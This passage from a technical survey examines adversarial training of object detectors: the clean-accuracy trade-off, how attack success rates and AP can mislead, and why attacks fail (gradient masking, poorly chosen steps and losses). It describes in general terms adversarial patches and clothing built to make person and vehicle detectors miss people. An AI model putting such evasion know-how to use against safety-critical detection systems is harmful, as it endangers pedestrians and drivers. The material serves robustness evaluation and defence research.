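Clean AP may also fall because detection data is scarce, which is one of Li and colleagues' reasons for starting from a robust backbone. Doubling the length of training with the robust backbone raised clean AP50 only from 69.7 to 70.1 and slightly lowered AP50 under attack. This result fits the explanation, since more passes over the same images did not help much, and it suggests that adding images might. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* also lists methods that ease the trade-off for classifiers by adding unlabelled images.

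There is little direct evidence on whether a shortage of data causes the drop in detectors. COCO has 118,287 training images, seven times as many as VOC, and Li and colleagues used half the budget on it. Faster R-CNN with an ordinary backbone still lost 21 points on COCO, compared with 22 on VOC. But COCO also has four times as many classes, so the comparison does not rule out a shortage of data. A better test would train one detector on increasing portions of the same dataset.

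There is better evidence that adversarial training overwrites useful things that the network has already learned. With a robust backbone and the AdamW optimiser, clean AP50 on VOC depended heavily on how fast the backbone was allowed to change:

| Backbone learning rate, relative to the rest of the detector | Clean AP50 |
|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 64.5 |
| 0.01 | 67.5 |
| 0.05 | 69.0 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 |
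| 0.2 | 63.4 |
| 1 | 54.2 |

A frozen backbone can't adapt to detection. Accuracy is 15.5 points higher at the best learning rate than at the full rate. With SGD the difference is only 3.2 points, so the damage also depends on the optimiser. Even at the best rate, the detector remains 10.7 points below the undefended one, and overwriting does not explain this gap.

Earlier training on clean detection images also matters. When Li and colleagues began adversarial training with a backbone trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, clean AP50 was 44.6 with SGD, compared with 58.5 when the backbone came from a fully trained VOC detector. This may be one reason published accuracy losses differ so much. Dong and colleagues report a clean AP50 of 48.0 for MTD on SSD, whereas Li and colleagues, who started from a trained detector, got 55.3.

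Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary, or clean, images outside detection. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that work out where a photograph was taken by finding the best match in a collection. After three epochs of plain adversarial training, two pre-trained models had lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of clean accuracy, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 points with the paper's anchored method. Plain training eventually produced more robust models than the anchored method, but by then they had lost at least 13 points of clean accuracy.

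### The role of the budget

A detector trained against fainter perturbations usually loses less accuracy on ordinary images. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, applied Zhang and Wang's method with a budget of 1 to EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors numbered by size. Clean AP on COCO fell from 40.2 to 38.0 for D1 and from 46.8 to 45.3 for D3. On the same measure, Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN lost 16.1 points with an ordinary backbone and a budget of 4. The detectors and training schedules also differed, so the budget probably explains only part of this gap.

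Their own method, Det-AdvProp, raises clean AP, but it has a different aim. It uses attacked images to add variety to the training data, so that the detector improves on ordinary photographs and naturally degraded ones. For each image, the program keeps the stronger of two single-step attacks, as MTD does. It then trains on the clean and attacked versions together, but passes them through separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's features using their mean and variance. After training, the developer discards the layers for attacked images, and every test image goes through the layers for clean images.

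Det-AdvProp alone raised clean AP on COCO by 0.3 to 0.8 points across the six network sizes tested, D0 to D5. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since tripling the epochs of standard training raised D3 only from 46.8 to 47.0, while Det-AdvProp raised it to 47.6. But the perturbations had to stay weak, especially for small networks. D0 scored 34.7 with a perturbation budget of 1 and 34.1 with a budget of 3, slightly below the 34.3 from standard training. D5 did best with a budget of 2.

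These gains are not evidence of robustness to attacks, because the tests used blur, snow, noise and similar damage, as well as photographs from another dataset, and none of these is designed to fool a particular detector. Even a good result against attacks with ε = 1 would be weak evidence of robustness at ε = 8. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tested a single CIFAR-10 classifier that had been trained on a range of ε values. Its accuracy was 92.1 per cent on clean images, 86.4 per cent at ε = 1, 66.7 per cent at ε = 4 and 43.5 per cent at ε = 8.

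If the brightness of a texture rises and falls by three levels, an attacker with a budget of ε = 1 can only weaken the pattern, while one with ε = 8 can erase or reverse it. A detector trained with ε = 1 can therefore keep using the texture, which helps its clean AP but leaves it vulnerable to the larger attack.

### Attempts to recover clean AP

The simplest remedy is to include clean images in adversarial training. *IPG* uses equal numbers of clean and patched images for this reason, though its COCO detector still did somewhat worse on clean images than the undefended one. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, a larger share of clean images raised the clean accuracy of two CIFAR-10 classifiers by less than a point each, but at a budget of 8, one classifier gained 1.4 points and the other lost 1.6.

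Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, also trained on an equal mixture. They suspected that Zhang and Wang's large clean loss, about 25 points on VOC, was partly due to catastrophic overfitting from single attack steps that were too large, so they used steps of about 2.5 levels. They then added two terms to the training loss:

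$$\tfrac12 L_{\text{det}}(x+\delta) + \tfrac12 L_{\text{det}}(x) + \beta\left[1-\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big)\right] + \beta\left[1-\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,h_T(x)\big)\right]$$

Here h is the backbone's output, averaged over all positions in the image. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction, so the third term is small when the detector's features are similar for the clean and attacked versions of an image. In the last term, h_T comes from a "teacher", a copy of the detector trained only on clean images. This term pulls the features of the attacked image towards the teacher's. The weight β was 10 for YOLOv3 and 1 for Faster R-CNN.

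The table shows the results on VOC. Attacked AP50 is the average over PGD attacks of one, three, five and ten steps, with a budget of about 7.7.

| Detector and training attack | Clean AP50, plain | Clean AP50, aligned | Attacked AP50, plain | Attacked AP50, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, one step | 72.4 | 74.5 | 20.1 | 21.7 |
| YOLOv3, three steps | 60.4 | 67.7 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, one step | 83.4 | 83.4 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
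| Faster R-CNN, three steps | 82.2 | 82.5 | 13.7 | 26.0 |

Alignment recovered up to seven points of clean AP50 for YOLOv3. On COCO, YOLOv3's clean AP50 was 54.5 after standard training, 49.0 after plain adversarial training and 51.0 with alignment, so more than half of the drop remained. For Faster R-CNN, alignment hardly changed clean AP50 and mainly improved the results under attack.

More recently, Lébé and colleagues made the trade-off adjustable in LipSSD, their detector with limits on how far a disturbance can grow. They replace the usual cross-entropy, CE, with a version that has a temperature τ:

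$$L_{\text{CE}}^{\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tau f(x),\, y\big)$$

With a small τ, the loss stays high until the correct class scores far above the others. The network's class scores can change only slowly as the image changes, so a larger lead takes a larger perturbation to overturn. But the network can't achieve such a lead for every object, so clean AP falls. With a larger τ, smaller leads are enough to lower the loss, which improves clean AP but reduces robustness. Lébé and colleagues report better robustness with little loss of clean AP on KITTI, a driving dataset, and LARD, another dataset for safety-critical uses.

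### Does a lower clean AP indicate robustness?

A fall in clean AP is a drawback, because the detector makes more mistakes on images that nobody has tampered with. It neither proves nor disproves that the training has made the detector robust. When Xu and colleagues trained YOLOv3 without alignment, going from one attack step to three lowered clean AP50 by 12 points, while attacked AP50 stayed at 20.1. Li and colleagues found something similar in a classifier. They split it by depth into two parts with about the same number of weights and adversarially trained one part at a time. Training the later part gave lower clean accuracy than training the earlier part (76.2 against 80.6 per cent) and far lower accuracy under a PGD attack (9.9 against 38.6 per cent).

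Clean and attacked AP can also rise together. On COCO, Li and colleagues replaced the robust ResNet-50 backbone of their Faster R-CNN with a robust ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size. Clean AP50 rose from 49.3 to 55.4, and AP50 under the classification attack rose from 25.5 to 32.4. They did not report an undefended version with the same backbone, so it is unclear how much clean AP the new detector lost to adversarial training.

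## How can average precision and attack success both fall?

A lower attack success rate (ASR) does not always mean that a detector is more robust. Researchers often read it that way, and Guo and colleagues state the link as a general rule for classifiers. But a vanishing attack can only succeed on objects that the detector finds without the attack, and adversarial training usually reduces the number of these objects. ASR can then fall even though the detector finds no more objects under attack than it did before the training.

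### Counting objects before and after the attack

Suppose a test set contains N objects, and the detector reports only boxes above a fixed confidence threshold. It finds F of the objects on clean images, and the attack hides H of those F. Clean recall is F/N. ASR, defined here as the share of previously found objects that the attack hides, is H/F. If the attack reveals no objects that the detector had missed, F − H remain:

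$$R_{\text{attacked}} = \frac{F-H}{N} = \frac{F}{N}\left(1-\frac{H}{F}\right) = R_{\text{clean}}\times(1-\mathrm{ASR})$$

A perturbation may occasionally push a missed object's score above the threshold. If this happens to G of the N objects, it raises attacked recall by G/N.

The table applies the formula to 100 objects and three imaginary detectors. A and B have both had adversarial training.

| Detector | Found without attack | ASR | Hidden by the attack | Found under attack |
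|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90 | 60% | 54 | 36 |
| A | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| B | 70 | 30% | 21 | 49 |

Training halved ASR for both detectors. Under attack, Detector B finds 13 more objects than the undefended detector. Detector A finds one fewer under attack and 40 fewer on clean images, so its training has not made it more robust.

Setting the attacked recall of a defended detector (D) equal to that of the undefended one (U) gives a break-even ASR:

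$$\mathrm{ASR}^{*} = 1-\frac{R_U\,(1-\mathrm{ASR}_U)}{R_D}$$

The break-even value is 1 − 36/50, or 28 per cent, for A and 1 − 36/70, or about 49 per cent, for B. The defended detector finds more objects under attack than the undefended one only if its ASR is below this value. A's ASR of 30 per cent is slightly too high. A detector that finds fewer than 36 objects on clean images has a negative break-even value, so it would still be behind even if the attack never succeeded.

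ASR can halve without any object becoming harder to hide. Suppose the undefended detector finds 90 objects on clean images, 50 of them easy to detect and 40 hard, and the attack hides 15 of the easy ones and 39 of the hard ones. Its ASR is 54 out of 90, or 60 per cent. Detector A misses all 40 hard objects on clean images and loses the same 15 easy ones under attack, so its ASR is 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent. The ASR falls because the hard objects, which were the most vulnerable to the attack, are no longer in the denominator.

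Small objects could produce this effect in practice. They lose the largest share of their clean AP in adversarial training and remain more vulnerable than large ones afterwards. On COCO, the classification attack reduced the AP of Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone by 63 per cent on small objects (from 15.0 to 5.6) and by 45 per cent on large ones (from 40.7 to 22.2).

Detector B does better than the undefended detector under attack but misses more objects otherwise. If an attacker targets a share q of all objects, overall recall is R × (1 − q × ASR), and B's recall is higher than the undefended detector's only when q exceeds about 61 per cent. Few systems face attacks that often, but an attacker can choose the moment and the object, so an operator may still accept more mistakes in normal use in exchange for better performance under attack.

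### The replay experiment

The recall formula holds at one confidence threshold. AP covers all thresholds and accounts for false boxes, so putting ASR into that formula does not predict attacked AP. The relative drop in AP plays a similar role to ASR, because attacked AP equals clean AP × (1 − relative drop) by definition. A detector with a smaller relative drop can therefore have a lower attacked AP if its clean AP is low enough.

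This happened when Li and colleagues varied m, the number of times free adversarial training replays each batch of images. The table shows AP50 for Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC under 20-step attacks with a budget of 8. The relative drops in brackets are calculated from their figures. The class-weighted attack balances the losses between classes, as CWAT does in training.

| Replays (m) | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-weighted attack |
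|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 (66%) | 45.9 (39%) | 26.7 (65%) |
| 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 (54%) | 51.8 (26%) | 34.4 (51%) |
| 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 (52%) | 49.7 (23%) | 33.8 (48%) |

Going from two replays to four lowers clean AP50 by six points and raises AP50 under every attack by about as much or more. Going from four to six lowers clean AP50 by another five points and also lowers AP50 under all three attacks, yet all three relative drops shrink. A developer who chose the setting with the smallest relative drop would therefore pick m = 6, even though m = 4 has higher AP50 on clean images and under every attack. To match m = 4 under the classification attack, the detector with six replays would have needed a relative drop of 50.2 per cent (1 − 32.2/64.7), but its actual drop was 51.9 per cent.

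Li and colleagues give one result per setting, so attacked differences of one or two points may be partly due to chance. The fall in clean AP50 is larger, and no attacked value rose to compensate. All three settings are far more robust than the undefended detector, which scored 0.1 under the classification attack. The experiment is a reason to be careful about using the relative drop to choose between settings, but it isn't evidence against adversarial training.

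Some researchers nevertheless use such a ratio to measure robustness. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which tests detectors that work on laser-scanned point clouds, divides mAP (AP averaged over the classes) under attack by clean mAP and treats higher values as greater robustness. This ratio is suitable for comparing attacks on one detector, because clean mAP stays the same. Between detectors, though, a lower clean mAP raises the ratio. With recall in place of mAP, detector A would score 70 per cent and the undefended detector 40 per cent, although A finds fewer objects.

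Attacked AP can hide the same problem. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research on patches in treating the detector's own output on the clean image as the truth, so every detector has a perfect clean score. Detector A's "true" objects would be the 50 it found, and if it still found 35 of them under attack, its recall would be 70 per cent. This method is convenient for studying one detector under different patches, since it saves annotation and removes clean failures. But it also hides any loss of clean accuracy, which needs to be measured when comparing a detector before and after adversarial training.

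### What counts as a successful attack?

Published success rates differ first of all in how they treat objects that the detector misses without an attack. With the three imaginary detectors, the choice changes the ranking:

| Definition of ASR | Undefended | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by the attack, out of objects found before it | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Hidden by the attack, out of all objects | 54% | 15% | 21% |
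| Missed under attack for any reason, out of all objects | 64% | 65% | 51% |

Only the last row ranks the detectors by the share of objects they still find under attack, because it is 1 minus attacked recall. But it also counts objects that a detector misses without any attack, so Detector A would have an "ASR" of 50 per cent even if nobody attacked it.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) uses the definition in the last row, dividing undetected target pedestrians by all target pedestrians. Its detectors all gave clean pedestrians confidence scores above 0.85, so they probably missed few pedestrians when there was no attack. A detector that lost 20 points of clean AP in adversarial training might not meet that condition.

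*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) comes closer to the middle row. A video frame counts as a success only if the detector misses the person in the printed shirt and finds a person in ordinary clothes. The second condition keeps frames where the detector is failing anyway from counting as successes, but it doesn't show that the detector would have found the wearer in another shirt. If those frames stay in the total, they count as failed attacks, so a detector that often misses people in ordinary clothes gets a lower ASR.

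A control measurement reduces this ambiguity. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) tested clothes with a random pattern as well as optimised ones. The random pattern had an average success rate of 9.2 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for an optimised dress and 28.7 per cent for an optimised skirt. The random result shows roughly how often the detector fails on patterned clothing not designed to fool it.

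Attack success also depends on the confidence threshold. Suppose an attack lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.95 to 0.70. The attack fails under the threshold of 0.6 in *Physical Adversarial Clothing* and the threshold of 0.5 in the physical tests of *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025). It succeeds in the physical tests of *DISPATCH*, where Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) use a threshold of 0.9. They chose 0.9 because everyone in their videos was clearly visible, so they expected high scores. *Adversarial Texture* avoids choosing a single threshold by averaging ASR over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

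A fixed threshold can also make a comparison unfair when a detector's scores have shifted during training. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tuned the threshold separately for most of its detectors, choosing the value that best balanced precision and recall on a set of ordinary images. It also counted an attack as a partial success when the detector's box covered less than half of the person.

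Counting images instead of objects changes the result again. If an image contains k people and the attack hides each one independently with probability p, the chance that at least one disappears is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.1, this is 10 per cent for a single person and 41 per cent for a group of five. The same attack can therefore have an object-level ASR of 10 per cent and an image-level ASR of 41 per cent.

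Attacks with other goals need other definitions of success. The *APRICOT* (2019) dataset contains photographs of real printed patches designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. A patch succeeds if at least one reported box overlaps it with an IoU of 0.10 or more and has a confidence above 0.30. The overlap rule is meant to exclude detections unrelated to the patch, but when a patch sits on a bench, for example, a correct detection of the bench can still count as a success. Ordinary objects in the photographs aren't labeled, so such cases can't be removed automatically.

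A targeted attack on this dataset must also make the detector predict the class that the attacker chose. Ma and colleagues measured an ASR of 8.2 per cent for targeted attacks and 42.4 per cent for untargeted ones, averaged over three undefended detectors. A defence may therefore have few targeted successes to prevent. *Segment and Complete* (2021) reports a targeted ASR of 7.97 per cent for an undefended Faster R-CNN on *APRICOT*, and a slightly higher one after adversarial training on COCO. The paper suggests that the difference between the two datasets may explain the increase.

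Winter and colleagues found similar variety in the success criteria for attacks on the whole image. For EBAD, which changes labels, an image counts as a success when the chosen object gets the target label at an IoU above 0.3. For ShiftAttack, which moves boxes, an object must have no correct detection but must have a false box with the right label and sufficient overlap. Winter and colleagues conclude that success rates from different papers cannot be compared directly.

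### Failure rates without an attack

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* show what a fuller report looks like. Armory is a software package for testing defences, and CARLA is a driving simulator that supplied the images. For each detector, the tables list the errors made without an attack next to those made under it. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) defines rates with the same names, all at an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence above 0.5:

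- The disappearance rate is the share of real objects that no predicted box overlaps sufficiently.
- The misclassification rate covers boxes that overlap an object but name the wrong class.
- The true positive rate is the share of real objects that the detector found.
- Hallucinations per image are predicted boxes that match no real object.

In Armory's tables, the first three rates add up to about 1, so each object falls into one of the three groups.

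Two of the tests compare a detector with and without a defence. Each uses 20 images and a patch attack called Robust DPatch. The defence is apparently JPEG compression of the input rather than adversarial training, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Camera and detector | True positive rate, clean | True positive rate, attacked | Disappearance rate, clean | Disappearance rate, attacked | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked |
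|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street level, undefended | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Street level, defended | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Overhead, undefended | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Overhead, defended | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

At street level, the undefended detector missed 32 per cent of objects under attack and 16 per cent without an attack. An ASR that counted every missed object would therefore attribute to the patch twice as many failures as it added. The defence reduced the added failures from 16 percentage points to 14, but the defended detector found fewer objects under attack, 60 per cent compared with 65. Treating the true positive rate as recall, the formula gives an ASR of about 21 per cent without the defence and about 20 per cent with it. For the defended detector to find as many objects under attack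 as the undefended one, its ASR would have had to fall to the break-even value of 13 per cent (1 − 0.65/0.75).

In the overhead test, the defended detector had a lower true positive rate on clean images (0.54) than the undefended detector had under attack (0.57), so even complete immunity to the patch would not have made up the difference. With the defence, mAP under attack fell from 0.43 to 0.40, but the relative drop in mAP caused by the attack shrank slightly, from 34 to 32 per cent. Such small changes prove little about JPEG compression, because the test used 20 images and the figures are rounded to two decimal places, but they show that a ratio can improve while every accuracy figure gets worse.

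The comparison is simpler when the defence leaves clean performance unchanged. In another street-level test, the detector also used depth data and faced a different attack, Adversarial Patch. The clean true positive rate was 0.94 with and without the defence. Under attack, it was 0.75 without the defence and 0.83 with it. The implied ASR fell from 20 to 12 per cent because the defended detector found more objects under attack.

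### When a lower AP is the defender's aim

A good defence should also lower both AP and ASR when the test counts detections of the attacker's false objects as correct. The *DISPATCH* defence uses an image generator to replace suspicious regions before the picture reaches the detector. To test it against patches that create false objects, Ma and colleagues used 873 photographs from *APRICOT* and treated each patch as the "true" object. A detector gets a high mAP if it reliably reports an object where the patch is, which is what the attacker wants, so a lower mAP means a better defence.

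With Faster R-CNN and untargeted attacks, *DISPATCH* lowered mAP from 0.355 to 0.114 and ASR from 58.9 to 32.7 per cent, and both changes are improvements. In the same paper's tests of patches that hide people, the true objects are the people, so a higher mAP is better. Readers comparing the two sets of results need to check which objects the mAP refers to.

Which defence is best also depends on the measure. In the Faster R-CNN test, NutNet, an earlier method that masks suspicious regions, had a lower mAP (0.087) than *DISPATCH* but a slightly higher ASR (33.8 per cent). One likely reason is that a small box in the corner of a patch can count as a success for ASR, which requires an IoU of only 0.10, but not as a match for mAP, which requires 0.5. mAP also depends on how the boxes on patches rank against boxes elsewhere in the images.

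A detector that reported nothing would get a perfect score of zero on both measures, so low values are meaningful only alongside a test on ordinary objects. Ma and colleagues ran such a test on photographs of people. Average clean mAP over three detectors was 0.951 with the defence and 0.939 without it.

### What AP and ASR leave out

AP combines several kinds of error, so a fall in AP does not show which kinds an attack caused. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which studies detectors for radar images, lists missed objects, false alarms and shifted boxes as possible causes. It therefore also reports the share of objects missed and the number of false alarms per image. Its patch raised both more than an earlier patch did, to 41.3 per cent and about one per image.

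An ASR for vanishing objects does not count false alarms. In one of Armory's street-level tests with depth data, Adversarial Patch lowered the true positive rate only from 0.88 to 0.83, which implies an ASR of about 6 per cent. Over the same 31 images, however, false boxes rose from 1.2 to 10.7 per image and mAP fell by 24 per cent, from 0.87 to 0.66.

Counting the boxes that disappear can also mislead. *Fluently Lying* (2026) takes the relative drop in mAP and subtracts the percentage of detections that an attack removes. The result is near zero when mAP and the number of boxes fall by similar percentages. For one detector, at ε = 8, it was 63 percentage points. Since mAP cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, the attack had removed at most 37 per cent of the detections. Many of the remaining boxes must have been wrong or badly ranked, and a monitor that only counted boxes would have missed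 most of the damage.

In other cases AP is the less sensitive measure. It does not change when an attack lowers all scores without altering their order, even if the boxes then fall below a system's confidence threshold. *ARMOR*'s main measure of whether a patch hides a car is the average confidence over all real objects, which would fall under such an attack. But average confidence also rises if a detector becomes more confident about everything, including background, so *ARMOR* reports AP alongside it in its main results.

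### A stricter success rate for driving

Cao and colleagues argue that both AP and the usual ASR exaggerate the danger of patches in driving. A patch may break one pedestrian's box into several smaller ones, or shrink it until it covers only the upper body. If no box reaches an IoU of 0.5, the pedestrian counts as missed, and AP falls further because the small boxes count as false detections. But the car has still detected something in its path and would probably slow down.

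Their replacement, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), counts a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box at all:

$$A(b_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(b_i,d_j)=0 \text{ for every predicted box } d_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An image counts as successfully attacked if the patch hides at least one pedestrian from the detector, because missing one person is enough to cause an accident. PASR is the share of images that are successfully attacked, excluding images in which the detector reports no person even without a patch.

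The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Cao and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with two patches made by an earlier method, T-SEA, one using YOLOv4 and the other using YOLOv5. The YOLOv4 patch seemed much stronger by mAP, which fell to 28.3, compared with 44.7 for the YOLOv5 patch. ASR was almost the same, at 52.5 and 52.2 per cent. But the YOLOv4 patch hid a pedestrian completely in fewer images, with a PASR of 36.0 per cent compared with 51.0 per cent for the YOLOv5 patch.

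Attack designers can also aim for a particular metric. Cao and colleagues trained patches to lower both a box's confidence and its overlap with the pedestrian. For patches made on YOLOv4-tiny and tested on YOLOv3, their method reached a PASR of 56.7 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for T-SEA. ASR was the same for both methods, but mAP under attack was higher with the new patch (40.6, compared with 35.1), which would usually be read as a weaker attack.

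PASR is useful for checking whether a car has any sign of a person ahead. It is less suitable for comparing detectors before and after adversarial training. If the trained detector finds nobody in the most difficult clean images, those images drop out of the test, just as the hard objects dropped out of detector A's denominator. PASR can also underestimate an attack in a crowd, because a box on one person may touch the true box of a hidden neighbour. It does not count false alarms, or boxes placed too inaccurately for a system that needs to know exactly where someone is standing.

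### Separating location from class

Winter and colleagues address a different weakness of AP. A changed label can lower AP for two classes even if the detector still locates the object correctly. Their first metric, AP_loc, is ordinary AP computed with all classes treated as one, so it measures whether the detector locates objects, regardless of how it labels them.

The second metric, the Classification Success Ratio (CSR), is the share of all real objects that the detector both locates and names correctly:

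$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{TP}_c}{N_{GT}}$$

TP_c is the number of correct detections in class c, and N_GT is the number of real objects in the test set. An object counts as correctly detected if the highest-scoring box that overlaps it sufficiently has the right class.

AP_loc and CSR can be used together to identify a labelling attack. When EBAD attacked YOLOv3, AP_loc fell by 19.5 per cent and CSR by 51.0 per cent relative to their clean values. The detector still located most of the objects but mislabelled many of them. The 74.5 per cent fall in mAP would not show this on its own, because it could also have come from the detector missing objects.

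Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but the formula doesn't quite support this. Suppose a detector locates 80 of 100 objects and names 60 of them correctly, for a CSR of 60 per cent. An attack then hides 40 of the located objects, including 30 of the correctly named ones, without changing any labels. CSR falls to 30 per cent, even though the attack only affected localisation. Dividing by the number of located objects instead would give 75 per cent in both cases, because that ratio measures only naming. But it has the same weakness as the usual ASR, since a detector could raise it by locating only objects that are easy to name.

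Because CSR divides by all real objects, its values under attack can be compared directly between undefended and adversarially trained detectors. If the detectors correctly named every object they found, A would score 35 per cent, B 49 per cent and the undefended detector 36 per cent. Winter and colleagues convert CSR values into relative drops to compare attacks. Doing that here would give 30 per cent for both A and B and 60 per cent for the undefended detector, which would again hide A's lack of improvement.

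## How can an attack weaken when the detector has not become more robust?

An attack is a search for a damaging perturbation, and the search can fail. The perturbation that it finds never raises the loss above the highest value possible within the budget:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{found}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

A test measures only the left-hand side, the harm the attack's search finds, while robustness depends on the right-hand side, the worst case. If the left-hand side is lower after adversarial training, the worst case may have improved, or the search may have become less effective.

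*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) traces failed attacks to particular faults in the search. It repeats published tests of defended classifiers on 100 images each, first with the original attack and then with the faults corrected.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy under corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
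| Defensive distillation | Gradients lost to rounding | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Steps too small | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Images computed on the undefended model | 74% | 1% |
| Adversarial training | None found | 48% | – |

Under the original attacks, the first five defences looked at least as good as adversarial training, though the datasets differed.

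### Misleading gradients

PGD works only if the gradient points towards a higher loss. A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves the attacker without useful gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the way the defence is built, and described three forms.

Gradients are called shattered when they are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD does not move. But raising a pixel from 119 to 121 changes the rounded value from 112 to 128. Rounding makes this damaging change eight times larger, yet PGD has no gradient to guide it there. Athalye and colleagues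 attack such defences by running the rounding step normally but ignoring it when they compute the gradient.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random changes, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one version may not work for the next. Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation. If each of 100 operations halves the gradient, less than one part in 10³⁰ remains.

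Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defences whose developers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

Gradient masking was not found in the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, but a network can learn to mask its gradients without any special component. Training on single-step attacks lowers the loss only where the step lands. Suppose that, along the attack's direction, the loss is 1 on the clean image, 4 at half the perturbation budget and 0.5 at the full budget. A full-size step appears harmless because it lands where the loss is 0.5, although a step half that size would fool the model. This can happen in catastrophic overfitting.

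### Steps that are too large, too small or too few

Even with accurate gradients, an attack can miss the most damaging perturbation because its steps are too large. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value rises by 3, and the budget allows a change of up to 8. With a step size of 8, the attack raises the pixel by 8, past the peak, then returns it to its original value, and keeps alternating between the two. With a step size of 2, it raises the pixel by 2 and then by a total of 4, both within one level of the peak. Li and colleagues used smaller steps than earlier papers when they found that RobustDet had almost no robustness.

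An attack can also be weak because its steps are too small to use the full budget. Ten steps of 0.5 change a pixel value by at most 5, even if the budget is 8. Some attacks also make each step proportional to the gradient instead of keeping only its sign. If the defence shrinks the gradients, these attacks barely change the image. This happened in the original test of Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which combines several detectors of attacked images. When Pintor and colleagues tested one of these detectors with rescaled gradients and doubled the number of steps to 100, accuracy fell from 77 to 1 per cent.

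An attack that can reach the edge of the budget may still need more steps, because the best direction changes as the image changes. Raising the number of steps from ten to 100 broke the ensemble-diversity defence. Adversarial training can make it harder to notice that an attack uses too few steps. An undefended detector may fail after two or three steps, so a tester who chose the number of steps using that detector would think ten was plenty, even if the adversarially trained detector needs 50.

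A successful attack can also go unreported. PGD may find a damaging image at step six and move away from it by step ten. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, including torchattacks, returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

### A loss that does not match the goal

Attackers usually try to increase the same loss that the developer used for training, but the gradient of that loss can be zero even when the classifier is vulnerable. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a classifier to give extremely confident answers. If the correct class's raw score is 120 higher than any other, the other classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁵², which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then also zero. An automated attack that used cross-entropy left this classifier with 99 per cent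 accuracy, but the same attack reduced its accuracy to zero when it used a loss based on differences between the raw scores.

An attack on raw scores is sometimes weaker than one on cross-entropy. Against the defence in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy to 3 per cent, while the attack on raw scores left it at 68 per cent.

With detectors there are more ways to choose the wrong loss. TOG, a family of white-box attacks that Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, has separate versions for different goals. To make objects vanish, it lowers the objectness loss for an empty answer, ∅, meaning "no objects here":

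$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{obj}}(\theta, x^{t}, \varnothing)\right)$$

To create false objects, the attack raises the same loss, so the minus sign becomes a plus. The untargeted version raises the detector's whole loss for the correct answer. The label-changing version lowers that loss for an answer with the correct boxes but false labels.

On one undefended YOLOv3 detector, the untargeted version reduced mAP to 1.9, the vanishing version to 17.2 and the fabrication version to 37.1. The fabrication version may still have achieved its own goal, because false boxes lower mAP only if they rank above correct ones. But a tester who ran only that version and reported mAP would greatly underestimate how vulnerable the detector is. The same can happen with localisation attacks, which did much less damage to Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN than classification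 attacks did.

### Images computed for another model

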